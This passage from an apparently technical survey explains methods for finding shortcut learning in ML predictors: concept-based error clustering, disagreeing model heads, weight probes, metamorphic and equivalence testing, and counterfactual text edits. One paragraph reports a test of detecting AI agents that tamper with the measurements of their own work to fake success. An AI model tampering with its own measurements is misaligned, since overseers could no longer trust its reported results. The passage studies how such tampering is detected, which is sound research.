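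Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, cluster the predictor's own explanations. They use a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. From the images the network gets wrong, they pick the concepts that would change its answer most if altered. They cluster the images by the network's confidence in those concepts, favouring clusters whose images share the same concepts and the same mistakes about them. They name each cluster after the concepts that most determine which images belong to it.

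On the waterbird photographs, CB-SLICE should find landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In one version of the test, 78% of the ten most typical images in its best-matching clusters belonged to the right group. Domino, an older method that clusters images in a space shared with text, reached 72%, and simple clustering by visual similarity reached 11%. The gap between CB-SLICE and Domino was much wider over whole clusters, at 70% against 17%, partly because CB-SLICE sorts only misclassified images.

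The clusters also pointed to an unexpected dependence on size. The network classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly, so water alone didn't explain its errors. In one cluster it had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. But not every cluster points to a spurious dependence. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, one cluster consisted of cases where the network had read a 3 as a 2.

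Naming the groups of errors is the weak step. Domino's description of one cluster of misclassified women attributed the errors to "man". CB-SLICE ties the names to the network's reasoning, but it requires a concept bottleneck model and annotations of every concept that might matter. Less human labelling can be enough if the goal is only to sort errors into groups. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) requested labels for the errors whose group was most uncertain, and recovered several known groups of toxicity-classification errors with 2–10% of the available group labels.

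These tests mostly measure whether a method can rediscover a known fault. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that the usual benchmarks contain simplified spurious correlations, such as those between birds and backgrounds. Clustering would also have failed on the PadChest network, because while disease and X-ray acquisition stayed paired, the network's few errors would have had little to do with the acquisition.

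### Disagreement between equally accurate models

Comparing two models that have learned different rules can reveal a shortcut that never fails in training. In the pictures of stars and moons, a network that used shape and one that used location would agree on every training picture but disagree on a star in the top left corner. Noticing the disagreement doesn't require a label for that picture. But separately trained networks may all learn the same easy rule.

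*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a method that trains one network with two or more outputs, or heads. All heads must give the correct label on the labelled training data, but they must disagree on some of the unlabelled inputs from the conditions of use. The number of inputs on which they must disagree depends on the mix rate, the share of these unlabelled inputs on which the core feature and the shortcut indicate different labels. The user doesn't know this rate but sets a lower bound for it.

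With two heads and the labels 0 and 1, ACE estimates for each unlabelled input how likely it is that the first head answers 0 and the second 1, and how likely the reverse is. It takes the *k* inputs with the highest probability of each kind of disagreement, and trains the heads to disagree about those more confidently. If *S*₀₁ and *S*₁₀ are the two sets of inputs, and ℓ(*y* | *x*, *θ*) is the usual penalty for a head with parameters *θ* when its answer to *x* should be *y*, the added loss is

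$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in S_{01}} \big[\ell(0 \mid x,\theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x,\theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in S_{10}} \big[\ell(1 \mid x,\theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x,\theta_2)\big].$$

With 1,000 unlabelled inputs and a lower bound of 10%, *k* is 50, and ACE trains the heads to disagree on only 100 of the inputs. It repeats the selection during training, so a slight initial difference between the heads can grow into two distinct rules.

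Two earlier methods assume more about the unlabelled data. DivDis makes the heads' answers statistically independent, which suits features that differ in about half of the cases. D-BAT makes the heads disagree everywhere. In tests on six datasets where the shortcut never failed in training, each method did best at the mix rate it assumes. ACE with a lower bound of 10% outperformed the other methods when the true rate was 10%. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% or more but poorly below that.

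Daniels and colleagues gave both heads only the bird labels from the standard waterbird data, where a few training photographs break the link between bird and background. With a bound of 50%, one head classified the birds with 92.8% accuracy, and the other classified the backgrounds with 90.7% accuracy. Without the added loss, the figures were 84.7% and 63.1%. A tester who looked at the photographs on which the ACE heads disagreed would mostly see waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and could guess the shortcut.

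Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on detecting AI agents that tamper with the measurements of their own work. In the trusted training data the measurements are always accurate, so they look good exactly when the outcome is good. In one of two tasks, ACE distinguished real successes from faked ones almost as well as the best specialised method (within 0.01 AUROC), without using the measurements from the untrusted cases. In the other, it did worse than that method but better than the remaining baselines.

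ACE can't find a shortcut that also holds in the unlabelled data. If every available X-ray had PadChest's artificial pairing, the heads could disagree only about something else. Setting the lower bound on the disagreement rate too high also forces the heads to disagree more than they should. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the bound until the loss on held-out data worsens, but they used the correct answers to choose their cut-off for "worse". Even at the right rate, the heads may separate on an irrelevant feature. Disagreement also doesn't show which head is right. The researchers used test labels to match heads to features, but a tester would need a few labelled cases where the heads disagree, or an opinion about which rule the task requires.

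### Weights and representations

With access to the weights, a tester can look for a shortcut even if no available input exposes it. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called BEE, which uses models such as CLIP that represent images and words as vectors in one space. In that space, a photograph of a fire truck lies near the words "fire truck". BEE adds a final layer with one weight vector per class and starts each one at the vector for the class's name. Training then moves each weight vector towards whatever helps to recognise the class in the data. If fire trucks often appear with firefighters, the "fire truck" vector will drift towards "firemen".

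To notice the drift, they need a list of concepts that should be neutral. A captioning program describes the training images, another program extracts frequent phrases, and a language model and a dictionary remove phrases related to any class. For class *k* with weight vector *w*ₖ and a remaining concept with vector *v*, the score is

$$s_k(v) = w_k^\top v - \min_{j} w_j^\top v.$$

A high score means the concept is much closer to class *k* than to the class it is furthest from. BEE sorts the scores for each class and cuts the list where the curve of sorted scores bends most.

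In a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, BEE linked "firemen" to "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firefighters, and checked them by hand. The classifier recognised the peafowl in every picture without firefighters. With firefighters present, it recognised 5.3% and answered "fire truck" for 93.4%, although no picture contained a truck. The presence of a second subject wouldn't by itself explain that answer, though it might lower accuracy. On the same pictures, accuracy also fell for other networks trained on ImageNet, from 100% to 30.1% for ResNet-50 and to 81.5% for Swin-B, which suggests that the shortcut comes at least partly from the dataset.

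The effect can be much smaller. For a model that reads chest X-ray reports, BEE flagged the phrase "chest examination" as a sign of a normal result. Adding the phrase to every report lowered the model's recall of abnormal reports by only 2.2%.

Păduraru and colleagues also removed every exception from the training data, so that all waterbirds were on water and all landbirds on land. They then penalised alignment between the weights and the concepts BEE had selected. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the predictor does worst, rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. Penalising random neutral concepts raised it only to 46.6%, so BEE's selection of concepts helped. But in a similar test with hair colour and gender in photographs of celebrities, worst-group accuracy rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

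BEE can find only concepts in its vocabulary, so it would miss the noise that a photoacoustic device leaves above the skin, which no caption would mention. The filter can also let relevant concepts through. For example, the "spurious" concepts for offensive online comments included "hate" and "troll", which are arguably evidence of offensiveness.

A search within the representations themselves needs no vocabulary. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, start from cases of different classes to which the model gives the same answer. If it calls some landbirds waterbirds, whatever they share with real waterbirds in its representation may be the shortcut. The method looks for a small number of directions, the columns of a matrix *A*, and projects each case's representation *v* onto them:

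$$P_A v = A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top v.$$

It adjusts *A* until the model's final layer, given only this projection, produces the same answer for the correct and the mistaken cases, while keeping the projection close to *v*. It then retrains the final layer so that the projection no longer predicts the label.

On chest X-rays where the diagnosis was correlated with race and gender, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.0% to 75.0%, and on the celebrity photographs it rose from 45.6% to 83.4%. The best competing methods reached 72.7% and 77.8%. But retraining with randomly chosen directions also helped, so better accuracy is weak evidence that the method found the shortcut. The directions are also unlabeled, so a tester has to look at the images that score highest on a direction to interpret it. The search also needs examples the model gets wrong. When Zheng and colleagues used the waterbird training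 data, which the model already classified almost perfectly, the improvement was minimal.

### How many of the finds are false alarms?

Suppose a tester screens 200 candidate attributes, all harmless, and flags each one whose *p*-value is below 0.05. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the candidate is harmless, so the tester should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting none is less than 1 in 28,000. If the list also contains 20 real shortcuts and the tester catches 16 of them, about 10 of the 26 or so flagged candidates will be false alarms.

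There are often more tests than candidates. *UNMASK* (2026) tests each text pattern against each label, and a language model can propose hundreds of patterns. With 200 patterns and three labels, that makes 600 tests and 30 expected false alarms. BEE compares a few hundred concepts with 1,000 ImageNet classes, which makes several hundred thousand pairs.

The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 candidates, each needs a *p*-value of at most 0.00025, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. Weaker shortcuts will often miss this threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged candidates. It sorts the *p*-values, compares the smallest with 0.00025, the second with 0.0005, the third with 0.00075 and so on, and flags everything up to the last one within its limit. If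 the four smallest are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0006 and 0.0012, and the rest are far above their limits, it flags three candidates, while the strict rule flags two.

However, candidates are rarely independent. For example, "water", "lake", "pond" and "boat" tend to occur in the same photographs. The average is still ten false alarms, but they tend to occur together, so one screen may produce hardly any and another thirty. *Co-sufficient weighting* (2026) also cites a recent result that the guarantee of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can fail for some correlated tests. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), which screens features inside neural networks, uses knockoffs instead. These are artificial candidates with the same correlations among themselves as the real ones but no connection to the outcome. Like null edits, they show how large a score can get when there is no dependence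 to find.

A second test on new data removes most chance findings. *UNMASK* applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to one part of the data and retests the surviving patterns on another. If the tests were independent and used the 5% level both times, the ten false alarms would fall to an average of 0.5. Retesting won't remove real correlations that the predictor ignores or that are legitimate. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of spurious correlations in the stored experience of AI agents, therefore also edits the data to break each suspected link, and accepts a candidate only if both checks agree.

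The searches through errors, disagreements, weights and representations have no comparable guarantee. Konforti and colleagues rank their clusters by consistency because some contain only noise. BEE sets its cut-off where the sorted scores bend most, but almost any sorted list has such a point. Păduraru and colleagues confirmed three ImageNet links with 1,000 pictures each, but they picked those three, so the share of false alarms in the full list is unknown. A tester can estimate that share by running the same search where there is nothing to find. Pavlak and colleagues did this for recorded attributes by shuffling the attribute values and measuring the scores that chance alone produced.

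In a large dataset even trivial associations are statistically significant, so testers can't use significance to decide what to examine first. All the attributes of HAM10000 passed the detectability test, so Pavlak and colleagues had to rank them by score. *UNMASK* also requires a minimum strength of association as well as a low *p*-value. If the next step is to test the predictor itself, these thresholds can be fairly lenient, because a false alarm adds one more test, whereas a shortcut missed during screening may never be tested.

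## Testing a predictor on pairs of inputs

A tester can check for a suspected dependence by comparing the predictor's outputs on an input and another version of it. The tester doesn't need the correct answer for either input, because the expected invariance is only that the two outputs should match. The pair may be two scans of the same slide, or a case description and a copy with the patient's gender changed.

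This method comes from software testing. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed it in 1998 under the name metamorphic testing. Their report, which they later posted online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), starts from an input that a program seems to have handled correctly and derives further inputs that may reveal errors the first one missed. A metamorphic relation states how the outputs should be related when the inputs are related in a certain way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as

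$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; R_o\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)\big).$$

For a program that squares numbers, the input relation *R*ᵢ could be that one input is the negative of the other, and the output relation *R*ₒ that the outputs are equal. An expected invariance is a relation of this kind in which *R*ₒ is equality. Other relations require the output to change. The same relation can be used to test any number of unlabelled inputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have used the method.

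### How many violations are real faults?

Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 earlier papers. They programmed 36 of them and ran about 560,000 tests on three language models: GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tasks were to answer questions about a passage, judge whether one sentence follows from another, rate sentiment, or identify how two people or things are related. The models violated the tested relation in 18% of tests on average, and the rate for individual relations ranged from almost 0% to 80%.

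The researchers then checked 967 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of violation counted as much as common ones, and the share of real faults among all violations could be different. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing software, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

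The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty edit. Under one relation, a misspelling should not change the answer, but the software changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Some edits that should have changed the answer altered the input too little. Hermes 2 made the more complex edits, and the researchers did only preliminary checks on them.

Other false alarms arose when the software compared the outputs. In question answering, 31% of them occurred because it treated two answers that both meant "unknown" as different. In naming relations, 24% occurred because several answers were right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer before the edit and the other afterwards has made no mistake.

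Repeating a test doesn't separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 21% of the real faults recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by faulty edits. A faulty edit stays the same in every run, while a real fault may depend on the words the model generates.

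Paired tests also miss many errors. In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the model still satisfied the relation. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the model violated the relation. The paired tests therefore passed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers. In about 11% of the tests, however, the original answer was right and only the comparison revealed a problem. The missed errors matter less for finding spurious dependence than for testing general quality, since a paired test is only meant to detect dependence on the edited feature.

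### When the relation doesn't apply

A violation may also mean that the relation has an exception. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, look for such exceptions by searching for patterns in the inputs that violate a relation. They demonstrate the method on 100 random pairs of digits and a small calculator that works correctly, so any violation is an exception to the relation. Under one relation, multiplying both inputs by the same number, greater than one, should increase the result. For addition, this failed in 1% of cases, when both digits were zero. For multiplication, it failed in 11%, whenever either digit was zero. For subtraction, a rule-mining program found that it failed whenever the first digit was smaller than or equal to the second.

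With a learned predictor, a pattern in the failures may itself be the fault. Suppose changing the scanner alters the diagnosis only on slides with pale staining. One scanner may be unable to capture pale slides properly, in which case the tester should add an exception, or the predictor may have learned a shortcut that matters only when the tissue is hard to read. A pathologist would have to look at the slides to tell which. Duque-Torres and colleagues also assume that a relation that fails every time doesn't apply, unless the tester sees an obvious fault. A tester who followed this rule mechanically could excuse a predictor whose diagnosis depended on the scanner alone.

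Labelled data can show that a relation is wrong without involving a predictor. In *Testing for geometric invariance and equivariance*, Christie and Aston (2022) test whether the true function, which gives the correct output for each input, is invariant to a transformation such as mirroring. They assume a known bound *V*(*x*, *x*′) on how much the correct output can differ between two inputs. The bound could, for example, be proportional to the distance between the inputs.

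The test picks a labelled input *x*ᵢ at random, transforms it into *gx*ᵢ, and finds the labelled input *x*ⱼ that is closest to the result. If the invariance holds, *gx*ᵢ has the same correct output as *x*ᵢ, so the labels *y*ᵢ and *y*ⱼ can differ by at most *V*(*gx*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) plus the noise in the labels. The test counts how often

$$|y_i - y_j| - V(gx_i, x_j) \ge t,$$

where *t* is a threshold that noise alone exceeds with a known small probability. If that probability is 5%, about 10 of 200 draws should exceed the threshold. A count of 20 or more would have a probability of about 0.3%, so the tester would reject the invariance.

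Christie and Aston applied this to handwritten digits, with 1,000 draws for each. They assumed noise-free labels, so a single excess was enough to reject an invariance. For the seven digits that look different in a mirror, they found between 2 and 49 excesses, so they rejected mirror invariance for all seven. They found none for quarter turns, even for the digit 6, although two quarter turns make a 6 look like a 9. The data for the digit 6 contained only sixes and mirrored sixes, with no 9s to contradict the invariance.

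The result also depends on the assumed bound. In simulations with 300 data points and 300 draws, the test rejected a false invariance 95% of the time under one bound and 2% of the time under a bound twice as loose. Christie and Aston offer a variant that requires knowing the form of the bound but not its scale, but it seemed to reject true invariances slightly too often in small samples.

They also warn that a high *p*-value is not strict evidence of invariance. Reversing the test cannot prove exact invariance, because every invariant function has non-invariant functions arbitrarily close to it, which we cannot rule out with a finite sample. They suggest instead testing whether the departure from invariance exceeds a threshold.

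### Why "no change at all" is the wrong hypothesis

Most statistical tests of invariance use exact equality as the null hypothesis. To compare two scanners, for example, a tester could calculate the average difference in score, then recalculate it many times with the scanner labels swapped at random within each pair. If the actual difference is more extreme than 95% of the recalculated ones, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the scanner makes no difference. *Multiple testing* (2026) shows that such group invariance tests reject a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time when the tester sets that level. *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (2024) proves a similar guarantee that also covers continuous families of transformations, such as rotations by any angle.

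*Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing* (Pandeva, Forré and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that lets the tester keep collecting data for as long as necessary. In the test, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that a neural network can distinguish two sets of outputs, for example a predictor's outputs on edited inputs and its outputs on the originals. If the two sets of outputs have the same distribution, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. If the distributions differ at all and the network learns well enough, the money eventually reaches 20 units.

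A single changed decision is enough to refute exact invariance, which is a drawback when the invariance is only approximate. Suppose a predictor changes its decision on 1 in 1,000 valid edits and the allowance is 3%. The chance of seeing at least one change is about 10% in 100 pairs and over 99% in 5,000. The predictor will probably pass a small test of exact invariance and fail a large one, although it is well within the allowance.

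The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, illustrate this with an earlier comparison of two methods for training a neural network. With two training runs per method, the average AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other, but the experiment had only about a 3% chance of establishing that the methods were within 0.01. It would have needed about twelve runs per method for an 80% chance, even if the methods were exactly equal. A larger test set reduces only the variation from the choice of test cases, so only more runs can reduce the uncertainty due to variation between runs. The same applies to any test meant to support conclusions about a training method rather than one trained predictor.

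### Testing against the allowance

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester starts from the hypothesis that the difference Δ is at least as large as a margin *δ*, fixed before the experiment, and tries to reject it:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge \delta \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: |\Delta| < \delta.$$

The approach originated in drug regulation, where a generic drug must match the original within a set range. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of +*δ* or more and the other to rule out a difference of −*δ* or less. Knopov and Shvai show that both succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the tester claims equivalence only if both succeed. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) applies the method to paired differences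 across ten language models, with a margin of 0.03, twice a measured tolerance.

A flip rate can't be negative, so only the interval's upper limit is needed to show that the rate is within the allowance. If the lower limit is above the allowance, the test shows that the rate exceeds it. If the interval includes the allowance, the test is inconclusive. The table shows results for an allowance of 3% and 1,000 pairs, assuming that every edit is valid.

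| Flips in 1,000 pairs | 90% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9% to 2.3% | Within the allowance |
| 30 | 2.2% to 4.0% | Undecided |
| 45 | 3.5% to 5.7% | Beyond the allowance |

A smaller test could be inconclusive even at the lowest of these flip rates. With 3 flips in 200 pairs, the rate is again 1.5%, but the upper limit is 3.8%. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, so five edits of one text shouldn't count as five pairs.

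The term "equivalence test" has more than one meaning. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), the null hypothesis is that a rate lies within a tolerance of one half. Rejecting it shows that the rate is beyond the tolerance, while failing to reject it could mean either that the rate is within the tolerance or that the data are inconclusive.

If the allowance is relative to null edits, the tester needs an interval for the difference between two flip rates. For DeepSeek-R1 on the 919 medical questions, the flip rate was 14.9% after gender edits and 14.1% after paraphrases. If we treat the two rates as independent, the upper limit for the difference is about 3.5 percentage points. The model would pass with an allowance of 4 points, but the result would be undecided with an allowance of 3.

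### Bounds for faulty edits

These calculations assume that no edit changed the correct answer. Suppose instead that a validator accepted 1,000 edits and 50 of them were false accepts, meaning they did change the correct answer, but we don't know which 50. Suppose also that the predictor changed its decision on 120 of the 1,000. If those 120 include all 50 false accepts, the predictor changed its decision on 70 of the 950 valid edits, or 7.4%. If they include none, it changed its decision on 120 of the 950, or 12.6%.

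In general, let *a* be the flip rate on accepted edits and *d* the share of them that are false accepts. If *v* is the flip rate on valid edits and *w* the rate on false accepts, then

$$a = (1-d)\,v + d\,w.$$

Solving for *v* and setting *w* first to 1 and then to 0 gives

$$\frac{a-d}{1-d} \;\le\; v \;\le\; \frac{a}{1-d}.$$

When *d* is at least *a*, the lower bound is zero, because false accepts could explain every flip. *Skip sequencing* (2008) gives the same bounds for surveys in which some people answer wrongly, and credits them to a 1995 paper by Horowitz and Manski.

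These bounds apply to the inputs that received valid edits. If all 1,000 edits had been valid, the 50 inputs with faulty edits might all have produced flips or none, so the range for the overall flip rate widens to between *a* − *d* and *a* + *d*, or 7% to 17%. The narrower range applies to all the inputs only if the faulty edits are unrelated to how the predictor would have reacted to valid ones. This could easily be false, since long texts may be harder to edit and also harder for the predictor. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) makes the same distinction between contaminated data, where errors are independent of the true values, and corrupted data, where they may not be.

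### How large an audit does a claim need?

The tester usually has to estimate the share of false accepts by having people check a random sample of accepted edits. The estimates of this share and the flip rate both have sampling error. To be 95% confident in the lower bound, the tester can combine a lower limit for *a* with an upper limit for *d*, each at 97.5% confidence. Clopper–Pearson limits, which come from exact binomial probabilities, are suitable.

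With 120 flips in 1,000 pairs, the lower limit for *a* is 10.05%. If people audit 200 edits and find 10 false accepts, the upper limit for *d* is 9.0%. The lower bound on the valid flip rate is then

$$\frac{0.1005-0.090}{1-0.090} \approx 0.012,$$

or about 1%, so the test hasn't shown that the predictor exceeds an allowance of 3%. If people instead audit 2,000 edits and find 100 false accepts, the bound is about 4%, and the test has shown it. The table assumes that each audit finds 5% false accepts.

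| Edits audited | Upper limit for false accepts | Lower bound on valid flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.0% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| 2,000 | 6.0% | 4.3% |

Showing that the valid flip rate exceeds an allowance *ε* requires an upper limit for *d* below (*a*ₗ − *ε*)/(1 − *ε*), where *a*ₗ is the lower limit for *a*. Here that threshold is just under 7.3%, and getting below it takes an audit of slightly more than 500 edits if 5% are false accepts. An audit of exactly that size would often be too small, because it could find more than 5% by chance. Testing more pairs helps less than auditing more edits. With unlimited pairs, a flip rate of exactly 12% and the audit of 200 edits, the lower bound on the valid flip rate would be 3.3%.

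Auditing only the edits that caused flips often takes less work. The number of flips on valid edits, divided by the number of accepted edits, can't exceed the valid flip rate, since there are at least as many accepted edits as valid ones. In the example, people would check only 120 edits. Even if all 50 false accepts were among them, the 70 confirmed flips in 1,000 pairs would give a lower limit of 5.5%, which is higher than the limit from the random audit of 2,000 edits. The auditors shouldn't know which edits caused flips, because they might judge those edits differently. Mixing in some edits that caused no flip would help conceal this.

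A tester may be unable to show that even a perfect predictor is within the allowance, because such a predictor changes its decision whenever an edit changes the correct answer. If 5% of accepted edits do so, it will have a flip rate of 5% and an upper bound of 5.3%. No random audit, however large, could then show that it is within an allowance of 3%. The tester needs a better validator or must find and remove the false accepts among the flips. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses an upper bound of the same form, with an audited limit for *d*, in a certificate for trained predictors.

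### When average change and flip rate disagree

Alavi shows that a predictor can depend strongly on two shortcuts even if changing either one alone doesn't change its decision. Suppose a predictor adds 3 points if the core feature indicates "ill" and subtracts 3 if it indicates "healthy". It adds or subtracts 2 points in the same way for each of two shortcuts, and answers "ill" when the total is positive. For a patient with all three features indicating "ill", the total is 7. Reversing either shortcut lowers it to 3, so the decision stays the same. Reversing both lowers it to −1, and the predictor wrongly answers "healthy". A tester who reverses one shortcut at a time and counts changed decisions would find none, but the average score change of 4 points would reveal the dependence.

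A small change in scores can flip many decisions when many cases lie near the threshold. If 10% of the cases score between 0.49 and 0.50 and the threshold is 0.50, adding 0.01 to every score produces a flip rate of 10%. The average change in score can also mislead when changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the tester should average the absolute changes.

False accepts also affect the average change. If at most 5% of the edits are false accepts, discarding the 5% with the largest changes gives the lowest possible average for the valid edits, and discarding the 5% with the smallest changes gives the highest. *Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) describes the model behind this calculation, in which the data contain both valid and faulty values and only the maximum share of faulty values is known. If each flip counts as 1 and each unchanged decision as 0, the same procedure gives the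 bounds of 7.4% and 12.6%.

Any single figure can hide how the output varies with the size of the edit. In *ML4ML*, Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021) compared image classifiers' responses at every pair of rotation angles from −15 to 15 degrees, in one-degree steps. Twelve networks had almost the same robust accuracy (the share of images classified correctly at every angle), but the researchers labelled five of them as invariant to rotation and seven as not. In one network, the activity of an internal layer differed more between an upright image and one tilted by 15 degrees than between images tilted 15 degrees in opposite directions. Another network responded differently to brightening and darkening, which an average over both would have hidden.

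## Making counterfactual inputs and correcting for their flaws

A paired test needs a copy of each input that differs in only one feature. Producing such a copy exactly is intractable for text, as *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes, so testers approximate it.

*VoirDire* (2026) studies language models that grade answers. It splits the measured effect of an edit into four parts: the intended change, accidental changes to what the grader is supposed to judge, other accidental changes, and noise. Suppose a tester has a program lengthen an answer to see whether a grader favours length. If the longer answer contains a new mistake, the grader should lower its score. If the program also corrected the spelling, the answer is no more accurate, but the score may still change.

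These two flaws need different remedies. A validator can reject edits that changed the correct answer, and the bounds for false accepts account for any it misses. Accidental changes, like the corrected spelling, occur in almost every edit, so the tester has to measure them or make them cancel out.

### Four ways to edit

The oldest method uses templates, in which a rule replaces certain words or fills the gaps in a fixed sentence. The tester knows exactly which words changed, but the rule ignores context. For example, a rule that changes "he" to "she" will produce some descriptions of women with prostate cancer. Even a correct swap is only one way to express the change. Yang and colleagues point out that a tester could replace the pronouns or state the patient's gender outright, and a model may respond differently to each. The effect of gender therefore has no single value unless the tester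 specifies the wording, shows that several wordings give the same result, or averages over them.

Around 2020, researchers often had people write the edits. That year, Matt Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, which experts made by slightly changing test examples, usually so that the correct answer changed. People understand context, but they work slowly and have writing habits. For example, crowd workers who write sentences contradicting a given text tend to use words like "never".

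Language models have made rewriting text cheap. In *RATE* (2025), Reber, Richardson and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60. But language models also tidy the text, and they sometimes follow instructions in odd ways. To make one review start with a vowel, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend". When the text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until the researchers told it not to.

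The simplest way to edit an image is to cover part of it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* that this can destroy what the image shows and produce images unlike any in the data. A predictor may then react to the patch itself. They instead fill the region with a mixture of blurred pixels, average colour and coarse image content. This fill may leave more of the suspected feature behind, much as the corrected photoacoustic images still revealed the device. Generating new images, as Păduraru and colleagues did with peafowl and firefighters, avoids patches, but the new images can also differ in pose or lighting.

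| Method | Main advantage | Typical accidental changes |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | The tester knows every changed word | Broken grammar, impossible cases, effects of one particular wording |
| Human rewriting | Writers understand the context | The writers' own habits, such as adding negations |
| Language-model rewriting | Cheap and fluent | Corrected typos, tidier style, added or lost content |
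| Image editing | Can target one region | Unnatural patches, traces of the old feature, changes elsewhere in the picture |

### From a word pattern to a confirmed shortcut

*UNMASK*, by Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava, adds a series of checks to language-model rewriting. Its main task is natural language inference, in which a classifier predicts whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The search uses 5,000 premise-hypothesis pairs from the MNLI dataset.

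GPT-4o first reads the pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't require. Each proposal includes a line of code that returns "true" or "false" for any pair. One rule checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never", "no" or "didn't". A second language model checks that the code matches the description. This process reduced 625 proposals to 172 distinct rules. The same code can later verify that an edit has removed the pattern.

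The next stage tests whether each rule is associated with a label and repeats the test on held-out data. The test uses the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. The odds ratio for negation words and contradiction is 2.86. (The introduction gives this figure for "never" alone, but the results tables give it for all 21 words.) About 53% of pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with 28% of other pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten rules with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision.

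The remaining stages test trained classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models with similar designs but different pretraining. A screening stage uses counter-examples, such as pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. The rule passes if the classifier predicts "contradiction" more often for these pairs than for pairs without a negation word. All ten rules passed for both classifiers. But pairs with negation may also share other features that mislead a classifier, so the last stages edit the text.

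GPT-4o rewrites each pair to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The rule's code checks the removal, and the second language model labels the new pair without being told the intended label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. For each accepted edit, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x),$$

where *p* is the classifier's probability for the label *y* associated with the pattern. They confirmed a rule if the probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired test gave a *p*-value below 0.01. This confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

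| Pattern | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average change for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half the words in common | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
| High overall word overlap | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one of the texts | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
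| Negation word in hypothesis | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| Absolute words in both texts, negative in only one | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

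Both classifiers were trained on the same data and tested on the same edits, so the correlations in the data can't explain why three rules passed only for BERT. RoBERTa's probabilities changed by less than 3 points on average for these rules. Reliance therefore depends on the trained model as well as the dataset.

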